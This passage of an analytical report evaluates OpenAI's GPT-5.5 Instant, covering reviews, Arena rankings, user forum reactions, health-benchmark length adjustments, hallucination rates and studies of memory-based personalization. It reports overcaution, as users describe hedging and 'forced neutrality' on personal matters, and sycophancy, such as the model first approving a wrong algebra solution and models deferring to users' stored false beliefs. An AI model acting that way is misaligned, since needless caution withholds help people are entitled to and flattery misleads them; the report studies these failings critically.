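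In a second article, *ChatGPT-5.5 Instant is now the default* (Tom's Guide), Caswell listed seven prompts for readers to try. All seven limit the length or structure of the answer. They include requests for an explanation of AI agents in exactly three sentences, a rewrite that is 40% shorter, and five news items of under 20 words each. Even the question about switching from an iPhone to Android includes an instruction to answer like an expert "who hates wasting time".

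Such prompts test whether a model follows a request to be brief, but OpenAI had promised a model that would be brief without being asked. GPT-5.3 Instant might have done just as well on them, and Caswell published none of its answers. It would have been better to ask both models the plain question about iPhones several times and compare the results. The article has screenshots for four of the prompts and stock photographs for the other three.

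After a day's use, Graham Barlow wrote in TechRadar's *OpenAI finally fixed the most annoying thing about ChatGPT* that he preferred GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant, which he had been using until then. He found the new model more concise and said it no longer felt "desperate to impress you every few sentences". He also found that it no longer ended with unnecessary questions and flourishes. His article includes no prompts, and he seems to have compared the two models from memory.

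Both reviewers knew which model they were using and had read OpenAI's description of it, so they may have noticed brevity partly because they expected it. Still, people who use ChatGPT every day can notice without a controlled experiment that it has stopped ending every answer with an offer of more help. The greater limitation is that the reviewers had used the model for only a day, which may be too short to get tired of any new habits.

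### What Arena voters preferred

Arena, a public site for comparing AI models, hides the models' names so that people's expectations don't affect their votes. As Arena's *How It Works* explains, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings.

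Arena turns the votes into ratings with a statistical model called Bradley–Terry. It gives each AI model a strength, and the probability that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A model with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in three votes out of four. Arena chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models even if they have rarely been compared directly.

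Arena added GPT-5.5 Instant to its site on 6 May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The site soon posted the model's first ranks on X, where it still called itself LMArena.

| Leaderboard or category | Rank of GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|
| Text, overall | 18th |
| Text, multi-turn conversations | 5th |
| Text, life, physical and social science | 5th |
| Text, legal and government | 9th |
| Images (vision) | 11th |
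| Documents | 24th |

GPT-5.5 Instant's overall text rank on Arena was a large improvement over that of the previous default, GPT-5.3's chat model. Peter Gostev, who works on AI capability at Arena, told VentureBeat at launch that the GPT-5.3 model ranked only 44th. But GPT-5.2's chat model still ranked 12th months after its release. It was 40 places above GPT-5.2-High, a version that reasons for longer, so voters were not ranking models by reasoning ability alone.

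Arena voters seem to have preferred GPT-5.2 Instant to both of its successors, which is awkward for OpenAI's account of its own progress. In March, the company had criticized the model as sometimes preachy and "cringe". OpenAI had updated it twice after release, so Arena may have been using a version without the worst of these faults. Another possible reason is that Arena voters judge one conversation at a time, and a reassuring line like "you're not broken" is pleasant in a single answer but irritating when repeated.

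The gap between 12th and 18th may also reflect only a slight preference. In the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, the first and fifteenth models were 34 points apart. On the usual Elo scale, a 34-point lead would mean winning about 55 of every 100 votes.

Arena's ranks are limited evidence of whether people liked the shorter answers. Voters tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, and Arena uses a correction called style control to reduce this advantage. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it would also partly hide any dislike of the shorter answers OpenAI had introduced.

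The Arena ranks don't reflect personalization, one of the two main improvements that OpenAI advertised. Models on Arena answer without access to the voter's ChatGPT account, so they can't use past chats, saved memories, custom instructions or Gmail.

GPT-5.5 Instant's strong result in multi-turn conversations suggests that it did relatively well when voters kept talking to it. But a few exchanges with an anonymous model on a test site are quite different from months of use. Arena's voters also choose to take part, and companies can test unreleased versions there under code names, which helps them pick the version voters like best.

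On 12 May, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats on its site that it had turned into anonymous comparisons. These chats involve longer and harder prompts, so GPT-5.5 Instant's first ranks are not strictly comparable with later ones. Arena found that voters in these chats favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, and it now corrects for this. This may be because a related model better fits the tone already set. If so, a sudden change in ChatGPT's style could annoy people midway through a long conversation, even if they would have liked the new style from the start.

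### Users who missed older models

The most detailed reactions from ordinary users come from a long thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*. People posted there to object to losing a model they liked, and several also missed GPT-4o. Their posts explain well what dissatisfied long-term users wanted, but a handful of people wrote most of them, so the thread can't show how common these views were.

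On launch day, OpenAI's promise of more concise answers disappointed some users. One asked why the company would make the model plainer and more direct, adding, "As if that isn’t already the case with 5.3." Another wished the release notes had a section on creativity, empathy and understanding people's intentions, but accepted that users like them were not the main market. This person wrote that the world was more interested in writing code and "asking for a cake recipe".

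One participant's first impression of GPT-5.5 Instant was better than they had feared. They found fewer bullet points and one-word sentences, more flowing text, and language that was "much more poetic and realistic". After adjusting the personalization settings, they got "a very kind 4o like tone", though they still preferred GPT-5.1. In her article with the seven prompts, Caswell also called the model the closest thing to GPT-4o she had seen so far.

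Barlow and this forum user both noticed less formatting, but OpenAI evidently thought there was still too much, since it promised fewer bullet points in its 28 May update.

Complaints in the thread changed as people used the model regularly. One post said GPT-5.5 Instant had at first seemed "a return to form", but then listed recurring problems. The user wrote that the model focused on the most obvious detail in a message and missed the larger idea, which made brainstorming feel like talking to a wall. It also hedged and recast observations as feelings, with phrases such as "You may feel…". OpenAI had promised in March to reduce unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, but for this user the problem had returned.

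In a later post, a user made similar complaints about OpenAI's current models in general. The user said that when they shared good news about a project, the model analysed why they felt excited, and that its answers followed a predictable pattern, "I don’t think it’s X, but rather Y". They said the model was turning into a "Customer Service Bot".

Several factors could explain why the later posts were more negative. Novelty wears off, and users notice a repeated sentence pattern only after many answers. The model also changed during this period, and one participant found it slightly worse after the May update. Most of the posts are undated, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

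Some criticism of "GPT-5.5" was probably about the Thinking model rather than Instant. In a forum post of 6 June, *GPT-5.5 Behavior Feedback* (2026), a user praised GPT-5.5 for hallucinating less but found it less thorough than GPT-5.4 on complex tasks. OpenAI never released a GPT-5.4 Instant, so the user was probably comparing Thinking models. In the longer thread, a translator from Southeast Asia wrote that 5.5 was "flatter and more generic" than GPT-5.4 Thinking on matters of class and local culture, and was probably also referring to the Thinking model.

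### The dispute over warmth

Users valued a warm model for different reasons. Some had regarded GPT-4o as a friend or adviser, according to DigitalToday. According to CIO&Leader, users come to feel that they know a model's tone and quirks, so an overnight change "feels personal".

One participant in *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking* argued that the best versions of ChatGPT had been good at working out what the user was trying to do. They analysed when the user wanted analysis, expanded on ideas during brainstorming, and matched the user's excitement when a project went well. The participant called this "rhetorical intelligence". On this view, a model that responds to good news with a list of caveats has misread the message, and making it more cheerful would fix only part of the problem.

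Arena's votes suggest that familiarity wasn't the only reason people liked GPT-4o. Arena's 22 November ranking placed a March 2025 version of GPT-4o 101st and GPT-5 Chat 126th. Voters therefore preferred GPT-4o to the chat version of the model that replaced it, without knowing which model had written each answer. Some may have preferred GPT-4o's answers because they were flattering, though.

The main reason to be careful with warmth is that it is easy to confuse with sycophancy in training if people rate both kinds of answer highly. For example, a user who plans to put their savings into a café might enjoy hearing the plan praised and then lose the money. A kind answer could say that the rent looks too high and still be encouraging about the menu. OpenAI had already had to withdraw one flattering update to GPT-4o, so it had good reason to err on the side of restraint.

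Critics in the thread mostly accepted this aim but disagreed with how OpenAI had pursued it. The participant who wrote about rhetorical intelligence thought "reducing sycophancy" had become a catch-all explanation for changes that had little to do with flattery, such as making a model duller or less likely to commit to a view. This complaint seems reasonable, since a model that hedges about everything isn't very useful, even if it avoids flattery.

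The translator supported less sycophancy but found newer models too reluctant to recognize manipulation and coercive control in personal relationships. They said earlier models would point out a pattern, while newer ones answered that nobody could know the other person's intentions. ChatGPT has only the user's account. If it readily agrees that a partner is manipulative, it may help someone leave an abusive relationship, or it may encourage someone to misjudge an ordinary argument. Solving this requires the model to judge how strong the user's evidence is and explain what would change its assessment, not just adopt a warmer or cooler tone.

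### Emotional reliance

A chatbot can also be so warm that people depend on it too much for emotional support. OpenAI calls this emotional reliance and tested GPT-5.5 Instant for it. According to the system card, realistic simulated users hold long conversations with the model, adapt to its answers, and try to draw out bad responses. OpenAI then calculates what share of the model's messages comply with its safety policies. Its standard tests check only the final answer, so they can miss a bad reply in the middle of a conversation.

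GPT-5.5 Instant did somewhat worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the models are equally safe, because a test can easily be too small to detect a slight decline.

In its online experiments, by contrast, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the online and offline results differed. The simulated users may have pushed harder than most people do, or the online experiments may have been too short for long, difficult conversations to develop.

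Both methods evaluate the model's messages but don't measure their effects on users. Someone could become dependent on a chatbot because it was always available and patient, even if every message it sent complied with OpenAI's policies. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow users for months and ask about their sleep, friendships and time spent chatting. OpenAI's description of the simulated conversations also doesn't mention memory. A model that remembers a user's divorce and asks how the week went might encourage more reliance than one that keeps nothing from earlier conversations.

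OpenAI wrote in the same part of the system card that it had made ChatGPT better at recognizing subtle warning signs in long, high-stakes conversations. Some forum participants suspected that safety measures like this were making ordinary conversations overcautious. One of them, who mainly used GPT-5.5 Thinking, had briefly described a personal problem while agitated and got what they called "almost forced neutrality". A model trained to detect distress could plausibly mistake annoyance for distress at times. OpenAI's tests would not count the needless caution against the model, since they penalize only unsafe answers.

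### Unease about memory

At launch, fewer comments were about memory than about style. On Product Hunt, a site for discussing new technology products, one user thought the model was a real improvement but found it odd that temporary chats seemed to refer more often to the user's other projects and conversations. The user wasn't sure whether this was new or just more obvious than before.

OpenAI said at the time that temporary chats did not use memory, so the user had either found a fault or misunderstood what they saw, perhaps because they had opened a regular chat by mistake. Either way, the comment shows why personalization can be unsettling. People often open a temporary chat to keep something separate, and even one apparent reference to another conversation can make them doubt that it is.

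Memory sources reassured some people. Another Product Hunt commenter called them the "underrated feature" of the release, because users of personalized AI often wonder why it gave a particular answer but can't find out. They also asked what happens when memories from different periods contradict each other. Caswell wrote in Tom's Guide that seeing the sources made ChatGPT feel "less like a black box". VentureBeat warned companies that the list of sources was incomplete.

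In the forum thread, the more common worry was that ChatGPT would forget. The participant who criticized the talk about sycophancy found GPT-5.5 Instant "much more memory-dependent than earlier versions" and said it worked better once it had detailed information about the user's projects, preferred tone and way of communicating. They advised others to build up this information deliberately through saved memories, custom instructions and repeated corrections, and feared that OpenAI might one day retire the older list of saved memories. These users relied on memory partly to recover the warmth they missed.

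If they are right about this dependence, it may help explain why people described the same model so differently, since someone with two years of saved memories would get different answers than someone with an empty account.

But more context doesn't always produce a warmer answer. Another participant went back to old chats with GPT-5.5 Thinking and found that its replies matched the tone of each one. They were affectionate in a chat that had been affectionate before, and distant in one where the participant had fallen out with an earlier model.

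## Whether answers became shorter without losing substance

OpenAI promised answers that were "tighter and more to-the-point without losing substance", but on its own health tests, GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer answers than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI gave average answer lengths only for these tests in its launch documents. The tests also provide useful evidence about substance, because they check whether an answer contains what doctors think it should.

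### Longer answers to health questions

The main test, HealthBench, has 5,000 conversations about health, each with a list of criteria written by doctors. An answer earns points for strengths, such as mentioning an important warning sign, and loses points for faults. Its score is the share of the available points it earns. HealthBench Professional applies the same method to 525 tasks from clinicians' work, including documentation and medical research, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) explain in *MDIA*, a paper about their medical AI system.

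The table shows OpenAI's results for four Instant models. The adjusted scores include a correction for length.

| Model | HealthBench: mean characters | Raw score | Adjusted score | Professional: mean characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 2,973 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 2,872 | 38.3 | 35.7 |
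| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 | 2,285 | 33.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 2,775 | 40.7 | 38.4 |

GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were 11% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's on HealthBench (roughly 33 extra words) and 21% longer on HealthBench Professional (roughly 82 extra words), assuming about six characters per word.

Answers to casual questions could still have become shorter. If the model matches its answers to the scale of the task, as OpenAI intended, it should write less about a talkative coworker and more about a difficult diagnosis. The average length of ChatGPT's answers therefore depends on how often people ask each kind of question. OpenAI didn't publish that average, and its 30% figure covers only the coworker example.

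Independent tests of other models confirm that wordiness depends heavily on the type of prompt. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply and counted the extra characters. GPT-4o added a median of 396 characters to one-line coding answers but only 58 when the prompt was vague or meaningless, whereas GPT-5.2 added 21 to the coding answers and 190 when the prompt was vague or meaningless. When the prompt was just "42", GPT-5.2 explained the reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* before inviting the user to clarify. A test using only one of these prompt types would give a misleading picture of which model is wordier.

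Those results date from January 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant. No independent study seems to have compared that model with GPT-5.5 Instant on length, formatting or follow-up questions. The method behind the results also ignores the symbols that produce headings and bold type, so it would not detect overformatting. OpenAI didn't publish counts of bullet points, emojis or follow-up questions, so the evidence that these became less common is mainly the company's own examples and reviewers' impressions.

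### What the length-adjusted scores show

OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much extra length alone raises HealthBench scores. It then set a length penalty for each test. Answers of 2,000 characters keep their raw score, longer ones lose points, and shorter ones gain them.

On HealthBench Professional, the penalty is 1.47 points per 500 characters. GPT-5.5 Instant's average answer was 775 characters over the 2,000 mark, so the calculation is:

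40.7 − 1.47 × (775 ÷ 500) = 38.4

GPT-5.3 Instant was only 285 characters over and lost about 0.8 points, leaving it at 32.9 after rounding. GPT-5.5 Instant's lead therefore shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.5. On the main HealthBench test, it shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.8, so length accounts for about 40% of the raw gain there.

The remaining gains suggest that most of the extra text on the professional tasks was useful. GPT-5.5 Instant also gained 2.7 adjusted points on HealthBench Hard, a harder version of the test, while its score on a fourth test, HealthBench Consensus, barely changed. But in these results the model added substance by writing longer answers, whereas OpenAI had promised shorter ones that kept their substance.

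Compared with older models, GPT-5.5 Instant comes closer to what OpenAI promised. Its raw HealthBench score was almost the same as GPT-5.1 Instant's, with answers 13% shorter. On HealthBench Professional, it matched GPT-5.1 Instant with answers 7% shorter. On HealthBench Hard, however, its answers were 18% shorter and its raw score was 1.7 points lower. Across the industry, answers have been getting longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the average output of models without a reasoning stage grows about 2.2-fold a year.

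GPT-5.3 Instant's answers were about 20% shorter than GPT-5.2 Instant's on both tests in the table, but they scored lower even after the adjustment, so it had cut too much. Much of GPT-5.5 Instant's improvement over GPT-5.3 Instant therefore made up for that drop. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 Instant beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 5.5 adjusted points but GPT-5.1 Instant by only 0.8.

A difference of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimated a standard error of about 2.3 points for their own system on the same 525 tasks. If the error for the Instant models is similar, the 5.5-point gain is probably real. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also cite OpenAI's score of 43.7 for answers written by physicians, which is higher than any of these Instant models scored. In June, though, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant now performed comparably to its frontier models on its health tests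 (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*), so the May scores were soon out of date.

Other developers have adopted the length adjustment. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies it to each answer before averaging the scores. But a single linear penalty treats a useful caveat the same as padding of the same length. Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that it also penalizes references and patient-specific warnings, and they want clinicians to check how length relates to quality.

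In their own experiment, they told their system to cut wordiness but keep the clinical content, which reduced its average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the adjusted score rose by 1.1 points, but the smaller length penalty alone should have raised it by about 4.7, which implies that the shorter answers lost roughly 3.6 points for content. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the score fell by 1.9 points. Both changes are within the margin of error, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that developers can get a model to drop a third of its text without losing content simply by asking it to.

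### Fewer false claims

OpenAI's other evidence about substance is a reported improvement in accuracy. In its announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially challenging conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

OpenAI had a language model with web access check the answers for factual errors, then calculated the share of claims that were false and the share of answers with at least one false claim. OpenAI chose difficult prompts and warned that the results don't represent ordinary use. It also tested prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, and reported a significant improvement there too. The gains were largest on the high-stakes prompts, so the improvement on everyday questions is probably smaller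 than 52.5%.

Both headline figures are relative. If GPT-5.3 Instant got 10% of its claims wrong, a 52.5% reduction would leave GPT-5.5 Instant with nearly 5% wrong. If the old rate was 2%, the new one would be about 1%. A model with a 5% error rate would still need constant checking, while one with a 1% rate might be good enough for many purposes.

The way OpenAI selected the flagged conversations may also have favoured the new model, because they came from users of earlier models. If GPT-5.3 Instant was one of those models, the test included questions it had already got wrong, and a different model could do better on those without being more accurate in general.

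### Whether brevity could explain the improvement

A shorter answer has fewer claims that could be false, so a model can make fewer errors per answer without its individual claims becoming more accurate. If each claim has the same probability *p* of being false and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

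| Answer | Claims | Error rate per claim | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| Shorter | 13 | 5% | 49% |
| More accurate | 20 | 2.5% | 40% |
| More accurate and longer | 24 | 2.5% | 46% |

Cutting the answer by about a third lowers the chance that it contains an error from 64% to 49%, even though each remaining claim is as likely to be wrong as before. Adding claims raises that chance, so a more accurate model loses some of its benefit if it also writes more.

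OpenAI's figures probably describe the error rate per claim. Shortening an answer doesn't automatically lower that rate, but it can do so indirectly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each claim. About 94.5% of claims were correct in 100-word biographies, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at around 500.

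The researchers tested several explanations. When they changed a correct fact in the first sentence of a biography to a false one, the rest was about as accurate as before, so early mistakes did not spread much. The amount of text before a passage also made little difference. But 400 words on one part of a person's life contained more errors than 200 words on each of two parts. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o first uses the facts it knows well, then turns to less reliable ones when it has to keep writing.

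This effect seems too small to explain OpenAI's results. Cutting the biographies from 500 words to 100 reduced the error rate from 9.5% to 5.5%, or by 42%. GPT-5.5 Instant achieved a larger reduction on high-stakes prompts, and drastically shorter answers are unlikely to be the reason, since its answers to health questions got longer. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o is an older model and biographies are a different task. Still, most of the gain probably came from better knowledge, checking or use of web search, which OpenAI also listed as an improvement.

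Error rates don't count omissions, so a model that never mentions drug interactions makes no errors about them. On HealthBench, an answer that leaves out something important misses the points for it. GPT-5.5 Instant met more of the doctors' criteria on that test and also made fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts. OpenAI used different prompts for the two tests, but together they are good evidence that the model did not become more accurate on medical questions merely by saying less.

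### When a model needs room to think

Cutting words can also improve a model's reasoning on some problems. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) limited models to under 50 words on maths problems and under 10 on reading comprehension. The larger models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, from about 40% to 67%. Hakim attributes this to their earlier tendency to elaborate until they introduced mistakes.

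Hakim ran this experiment on only 115 problems, about 8% of the total, selected because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Large models had unusual room to improve on these problems, and the experiment doesn't show how a word limit would affect the rest. The gap between large and small models did not shrink on reading comprehension. When Hakim asked for the final answer alone, with no reasoning, both large and small models became less accurate.

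That result matters for an Instant model, which does little reasoning before it answers and so has to do some of its working in the text that the user reads. If OpenAI trained it to leave out steps that look redundant, it could correct fewer of its mistakes.

### The algebra example

OpenAI's algebra example shows both the value of such working and its cost to the reader. A user uploads a solution to the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asks, "look okay?" The user has squared both sides but then made a mistake in collecting the terms:

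- The correct equation is x² − 3x − 6 = 0.
- The user wrote x² − x − 6 = 0, which gives x = 3 or x = −2.

The user rejects −2 because it would make the right-hand side negative, and settles on 3. But 3 doesn't work either, since √10 is not 2.

Both models first approve the solution, then find that 3 fails. GPT-5.3 Instant still treats the algebra as correct and wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution. GPT-5.5 Instant rechecks the algebra, corrects the wrong equation and uses the quadratic formula to get (3 ± √33)/2. Only the plus sign gives a valid solution, about 4.37, which makes both sides of the original equation about 3.37.

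OpenAI acknowledged in its commentary that GPT-5.5 Instant first endorsed the wrong solution, but preferred the model's answer because it later corrected itself. That is a fair reason to prefer it, but the answer isn't clear. It opens with "Yes - this is correct", praises four steps, including the expansion, and suggests a "tiny improvement" to the wording. The statement that the solution is wrong comes only after all this. A student who stops at the first line could hand in the wrong answer, and one who reads to the end has to work out which earlier statements still hold.

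The answer also doesn't explain the mistake very well. It shows the right equation next to the wrong one, but not how the user got the wrong one, apparently by adding x to −2x instead of subtracting it. A student who doesn't see this could easily make the same mistake again.

OpenAI's accuracy figures don't measure this tendency to accept mistaken premises. GPT-5.5 Thinking, a different model, has a similar weakness. The Decoder (2026) reported that the model challenged only about 45% of 100 plausible-sounding but nonsensical questions, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in code would affect customer retention.

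A better answer to the algebra question could have been much shorter: "No. Moving x to the right gives −3x, not −x. So x² − 3x − 6 = 0, and the valid solution is x = (3 + √33)/2, about 4.37." The model would have to check the solution before starting its answer, which would take a little longer but give the user far less to read.

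## Whether personalization helps users and whether they can control it

Personal context can make an answer shorter and more useful if the model picks the right facts, and worse if it picks the wrong ones. OpenAI published no measurements of how often GPT-5.5 Instant picks the right ones. Outside researchers have tested memory in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but no published experiment seems to have tested it in GPT-5.5 Instant. Researchers usually have to build or buy their own memory systems because, as *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains, companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features through the API. The experiments therefore give a good idea of what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it goes wrong in ChatGPT.

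### Whether people prefer personalized answers

Memory helps most when ChatGPT can't answer a question well without it. Someone returning to a job application would otherwise have to paste in their CV, the advertisement and last week's draft. The owner of the underwater camera would have to list the housing and both flashes again.

*MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a field study of a chatbot for managing stress. One group's chatbot could use data from a wearable ring, and about 41% of that group praised the chatbot's memory or its use of their data. One participant in the other group wished the chatbot "had longitudinal memory" so that it could look for patterns in their stress. But the ring sometimes logged runs as swimming, and the chatbot told one participant who had slept well that their sleep was bad.

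People can like the idea of memory without preferring the answers it produces. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, but it was given nine of the person's own memories for only one of them. The table shows the results of 821 comparisons. The figures for individual models come from the tests with the middle instruction.

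| Instruction or model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

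Overall, memory made little difference to how much people liked the answers, and pushing the models to use more of it made things worse. The results for GPT-5.2 are more encouraging for OpenAI. However, the researchers selected questions where memory changed the answer a lot, so the figures don't represent ordinary use. Many preferences were also weak. When ten participants repeated some of the comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

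*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) reports a similar result, using conversations from 50 real users. Human judges rated personalized answers as no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases. In both studies, AI graders rated personalized answers more favorably than people did. A company that relied on such graders could easily overestimate how well its personalization works.

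*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial at Google DeepMind, tested whether memory improves people's experience of a chatbot over time. The 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions noticed the personalization, but they didn't rate the chatbot as more useful or competent, or feel closer to it, than the other participants did. Ratings rose over the five days in both groups. But this was a rather hard test for memory, because the researchers assigned a new topic each day, so participants had little unfinished work to resume.

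Given these results, OpenAI's claim that the model "intelligently decides" when to personalize matters more than its claim that the model searches past chats faster. Faster search doesn't help users when their question doesn't need information from past chats.

### Irrelevant, mistaken and outdated facts

Language models often use personal information when it is irrelevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that people correctly ignored an irrelevant memory 86% of the time, while language models did so only 6% to 38% of the time. In one example, a user asks for a gift for a cat, and the model leans towards ideas for a lively party because of the user's stored preferences.

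Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call this over-personalization in *OP-Bench*. Their definition includes sycophancy and repetition, where a model brings up the same few facts in answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61% on their 1,700 test questions. The memory systems retrieved entries even for questions that had nothing to do with the user. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much weight as the question, after adjusting for length. Hu and colleagues mostly tested older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini.

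OpenAI's newer models do better. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions along with memories from unrelated parts of the user's life. These memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of the tests, but GPT-5.2's in only 4%. Even 4% is probably higher than the rate in normal use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad.

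A model can also score well on such tests by rarely using memory. When the memories were useful, GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of them in 23% of cases, compared with 2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only the memories that a program scored as close in meaning to the question. The strictest filter cut the average rate at which irrelevant memories intruded from 50% to zero, but the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A memory can matter to a question without being close to it in meaning, so a filter that strict might remove a user's peanut allergy when the model is asked to suggest a birthday cake.

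A gentler remedy is to sort memories by area of life before giving them to the model. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* that this reduced irrelevant intrusions by an average of 8.8% across seven models while preserving the benefits of memory. The reduction is useful, but most of the problem remains.

Some memories are already wrong when they are saved. Zhang and colleagues had a language model extract facts about users from their conversations, then asked people to check them. The most common problem, found in 54% of the facts the checkers doubted, was that the model had inferred too much from thin evidence. For example, it concluded from a single translation request that a user was learning French. It also mistook a fictional applicant's five years in marketing for the user's own experience. In a small follow-up,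 a second model flagged unsupported facts for revision, and the share of facts that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Developers could therefore correct many of these mistakes before they affect an answer.

A memory can also be true but no longer apply, or apply only to some tasks. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2026) tests for both. In one example, a user's preference for concise writing shouldn't lead the model to skip the detailed requirements of a team report. OpenAI's June memory update deals with facts that go out of date, such as a trip that has ended. Working out which tasks a preference applies to is harder, because the user may never have said.

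### Fewer options

Personalization can also remove good suggestions, as in the tea-shop example. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 open-ended requests for advice on behalf of 50 invented users. They pooled the models' suggestions, about 20 per request, and determined which would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of the useful suggestions when it had no personal information, but only 34.2% when it had a profile of the user.

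All the suggestions in this measure were useful to the user in question, and what the models left out varied with the user's gender, age and health. A woman and a man with the same needs might therefore get different career advice without either of them knowing. A shorter list isn't necessarily worse, since most people who ask where to have dinner don't want 20 restaurants. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in a separate statistical analysis, Wang and colleagues estimated that a profile reduced the share of useful suggestions by only about 5.5 percentage points, apparently on the same measure.

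Asking the model to first consider whether it needed the personal information didn't help much. When GPT-5.4 mini had both a profile and retrieved conversations, this instruction raised its share of useful suggestions from 39.1% to 45.4%, still far below the 86.5% it reached with no personal information. Users can ask for something outside their usual tastes or open an unpersonalized temporary chat, but they first have to suspect that something is missing.

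### Memory and sycophancy

Memory gives a model more opportunities to tell users what they want to hear. Jain and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and ask it an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts by people who other Reddit users judged had behaved badly. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

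Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations increased the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly, but it was already 41% without any context.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found in *Recalling Too Well* that later OpenAI models could be swayed by a memory containing an opinion about the question. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question on the same subject. They counted how often a model that had originally answered correctly switched to the user's wrong answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial systems that extract short memories from conversations.

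| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

GPT-5.2 mostly stuck to the facts on science and medicine but often gave way on moral questions, even though most people agree on the dilemmas the researchers used. Weaker models give way on facts too. Xiang and colleagues tested three models with memories that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The accuracy of the worst affected model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

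In PersistBench, GPT-5.2 deferred to users' stored beliefs in 59% of the sycophancy tests, the lowest rate of the 18 models. The median was nearly 98%. Pulipaka and colleagues had selected cases likely to cause failures, as they had for the tests of irrelevant memories.

The difference between the results for GPT-5.1 and the later models may come more from the memories than from the models. The students in Jain's study had used the chatbot for whatever they liked, so few of its memories of them would have concerned the dilemmas. Bensal's and Pulipaka's teams supplied beliefs that were directly relevant to the questions. If this explanation is right, ChatGPT's memory is unlikely to make it more sycophantic about a recipe, but the risk is greater when someone who has complained about their sister for months asks who was to blame for an argument at dinner.

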